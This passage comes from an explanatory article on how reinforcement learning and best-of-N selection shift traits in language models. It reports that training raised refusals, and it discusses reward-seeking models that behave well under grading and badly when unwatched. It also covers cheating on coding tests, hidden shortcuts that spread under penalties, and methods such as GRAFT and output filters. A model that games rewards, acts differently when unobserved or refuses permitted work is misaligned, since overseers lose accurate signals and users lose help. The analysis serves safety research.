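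Jagadeesh and colleagues found clearer evidence of transfer when they restricted the added data to health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a control run, the team kept the original multi-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. That run did not significantly improve any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved seven. Most of the change therefore came from the reward rather than the conversations' subject matter.

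Along with the intended improvements, training had the unintended effect of raising refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where some caution may be appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain all of the gain, because the trained model still led on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team compared only cases in which neither model refused. The average lead was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used prompts from real users, so the figure of 9.1 may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

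In an outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but saw much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

A developer can look for transfer between traits by training on one trait at a time and measuring all the others. *Character training side effects* presents the results of such tests as a matrix, with the intended effects on the diagonal and the side effects elsewhere. The matrix resembles the table of genetic covariances that breeders use, but it records the measured effects of training, including changes on prompts outside the training set. Building it requires a separate training run for each trait.

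### When thinking about the reward becomes a trait

Some traits could spread because they help on many tasks. Safety researchers worry about one such trait, reward-seeking, which is the habit of reasoning about how to earn reward, for example by considering what the grader will score highly. A reward-seeking model may behave well in training and badly when it expects no grading. This habit need not develop, because a model can also earn high rewards without thinking about them.

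The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when this would happen. Each output either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and each kind has its own average reward. The post calls the difference between these averages the skill gap, which is r₁ − r₀ in the covariance formula. Both kinds of output improve with practice, and how quickly each improves is its learnability. Progress in one training environment can also carry over to others.

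In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over either by getting more reward from the start and spreading before ordinary skills catch up, or by starting level and improving faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if the habit carries over between them and ordinary skills do not, because each environment then strengthens the same habit while the model has to learn ordinary skills separately for each one. In the simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to take over when it was rarer at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the required number of environments by about the same factor.

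The prediction that more varied training favours reward-seeking depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and that it generalises at least as well as ordinary skills. The post describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic and tests none of them on a language model. One of them is that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking version of the same skill. A commenter adds that many useful skills, such as arithmetic, also generalise well, so generalising well doesn't by itself distinguish reward-seeking.

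Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a more formal treatment. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test quantities instead of relying on qualitative arguments. The team also checked the framework against several reinforcement-learning setups. Like the Price equation, the framework tracks how common a trait is, but it is meant to identify causes that a developer could change.

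### What a selector adds

The Price equation also describes selectors, and for best-of-N it can be used to predict the shift in any trait of the text. The selector's weights, N · F(r)^(N−1), depend only on how an output's score ranks among the model's outputs, so a developer can calculate them from a sample of scored outputs before deploying the selector. For a trait that correlates 0.3 with the score, best-of-16 shifts the average by 0.53 standard deviations, as calculated earlier.

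Users see this shift at once, but the model itself changes only if the developer trains it on the selected outputs. Suppose the model learns to imitate the best of four answers perfectly, and the developer repeats the process with the same score. The trait in the model's own outputs shifts by a total of 0.31 standard deviations after one round, 0.53 after two and 0.70 after three, because this is equivalent to taking the best of 4, 16 and 64 original answers.

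Drift from selection can also add to drift from training. In the ideal normal case, training that raises the reward by one standard deviation shifts this trait by 0.30, and best-of-16 on the same reward adds 0.53. Auditing single answers would reveal only the shift from training, while auditing only delivered answers would reveal the total of 0.83 but not how much of it came from the model.

Training for the selector changes the drift in another way, because pass@k gives prompts different weights. The following is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Consider a small training step that can adjust each prompt separately and that reweights answers in proportion to the objective's signal. Let c(x) be the covariance between trait and reward among answers to prompt x, and p its success rate. Ordinary training moves the trait in proportion to the average of c(x), while pass@k training moves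 it in proportion to the average of

k(1 − p)^(k−1) · c(x)

With a right-or-wrong reward, c(x) equals p(1 − p) times the difference in the trait between correct and wrong answers, where p is the success rate on the prompt. The prompts that receive the largest updates therefore contribute most to the drift. Their success rates are about one in two under ordinary training and one in nine under pass@8.

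Suppose again that 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and let the trait be whether an answer is long. On easy prompts, wrong answers tend to ramble, while on hard prompts a correct answer takes more space.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| Long answers among correct ones | 30% | 80% | |
| Long answers among wrong ones | 50% | 40% | |
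| Covariance, ordinary training | −0.050 | +0.019 | −0.036 |
| Covariance, weighted for pass@8 | −0.003 | +0.106 | +0.019 |

With the same starting model, prompts and reward, ordinary training makes answers shorter on average, while pass@8 training makes them longer. Earlier measurements of drift may therefore not apply after a developer switches to a pass@k objective. Real models also share weights across prompts, so learning to give longer answers on hard problems could lengthen answers on easy ones. This calculation doesn't include that effect.

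### Penalties, ceilings, data and filters

Soubki and colleagues suggest, but don't test, subtracting a penalty γ · s from the reward. The trait stops moving, at least initially, if its covariance with the new reward is zero, which requires

γ = Cov(s, r) / Var(s)

In the copying example, this is 0.10/0.1875, or 0.53, the difference in average reward between copied answers and the rest. The developer needs a trait score for every training output, and the penalty can't act on anything the score misses.

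A penalty can speed up the spread of the cases it misses. Suppose half of a model's answers are honest and earn an average reward of 0.5, while 40% use an obvious shortcut and 10% use a hidden one, both earning 0.8. The average reward is 0.65, so the hidden shortcut initially spreads at a rate of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.65), or 0.015. If a penalty cuts the obvious shortcut's reward to zero, the average falls to 0.33 and the hidden shortcut spreads about three times as fast.

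Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this problem in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from answers that a monitor flags for cheating instead of penalising them, but confines what it learns to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the deletion could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

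A fixed penalty keeps the trait's average constant only while the covariance stays the same. A constraint, like the breeders' restricted index, adjusts γ during training to keep that average at a chosen level. This requires an up-to-date estimate of the average as well as the individual scores. But holding the average exactly constant can encourage the trait. In the copying example, once most other answers solve the problem, copying earns less reward than they do, so keeping it at 25% would mean giving extra reward for copying. A ceiling is better than a fixed target for a trait that is always harmful. A ceiling still controls only the average, so the trait could rise on medical questions while falling on casual ones.

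Changing the training data can keep the covariance from arising. In the arithmetic experiment, models trained with hints that were right no more than a quarter of the time did not learn to follow them. A developer can do the same for flattery or length by adding prompts on which they don't increase reward. The developer needs to estimate the covariance on the candidate prompts before training, but doesn't need to score each output for the trait during training. This method can't help with a trait that always accompanies good answers, or with one that the developer hasn't thought to measure. Counterexamples weaken a specific shortcut, but if the toy model of reward-seeking is right, simply adding more kinds of task could strengthen a general one.

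Filtering outputs at deployment requires scoring each one for the trait while users wait, and it does not change the model. Suppose a filter catches 90% of flattering answers and never rejects others. If drift raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 30%, the share among delivered answers rises from 0.5% to 4.1%. The filter still removes most flattering answers, but its rejection rate rises from 4.5% to 27%, and anyone who uses the model without the filter gets the full 30%. A developer who relies on a filter should record how often it rejects outputs, because that rate can reveal drift while the delivered answers still look acceptable.
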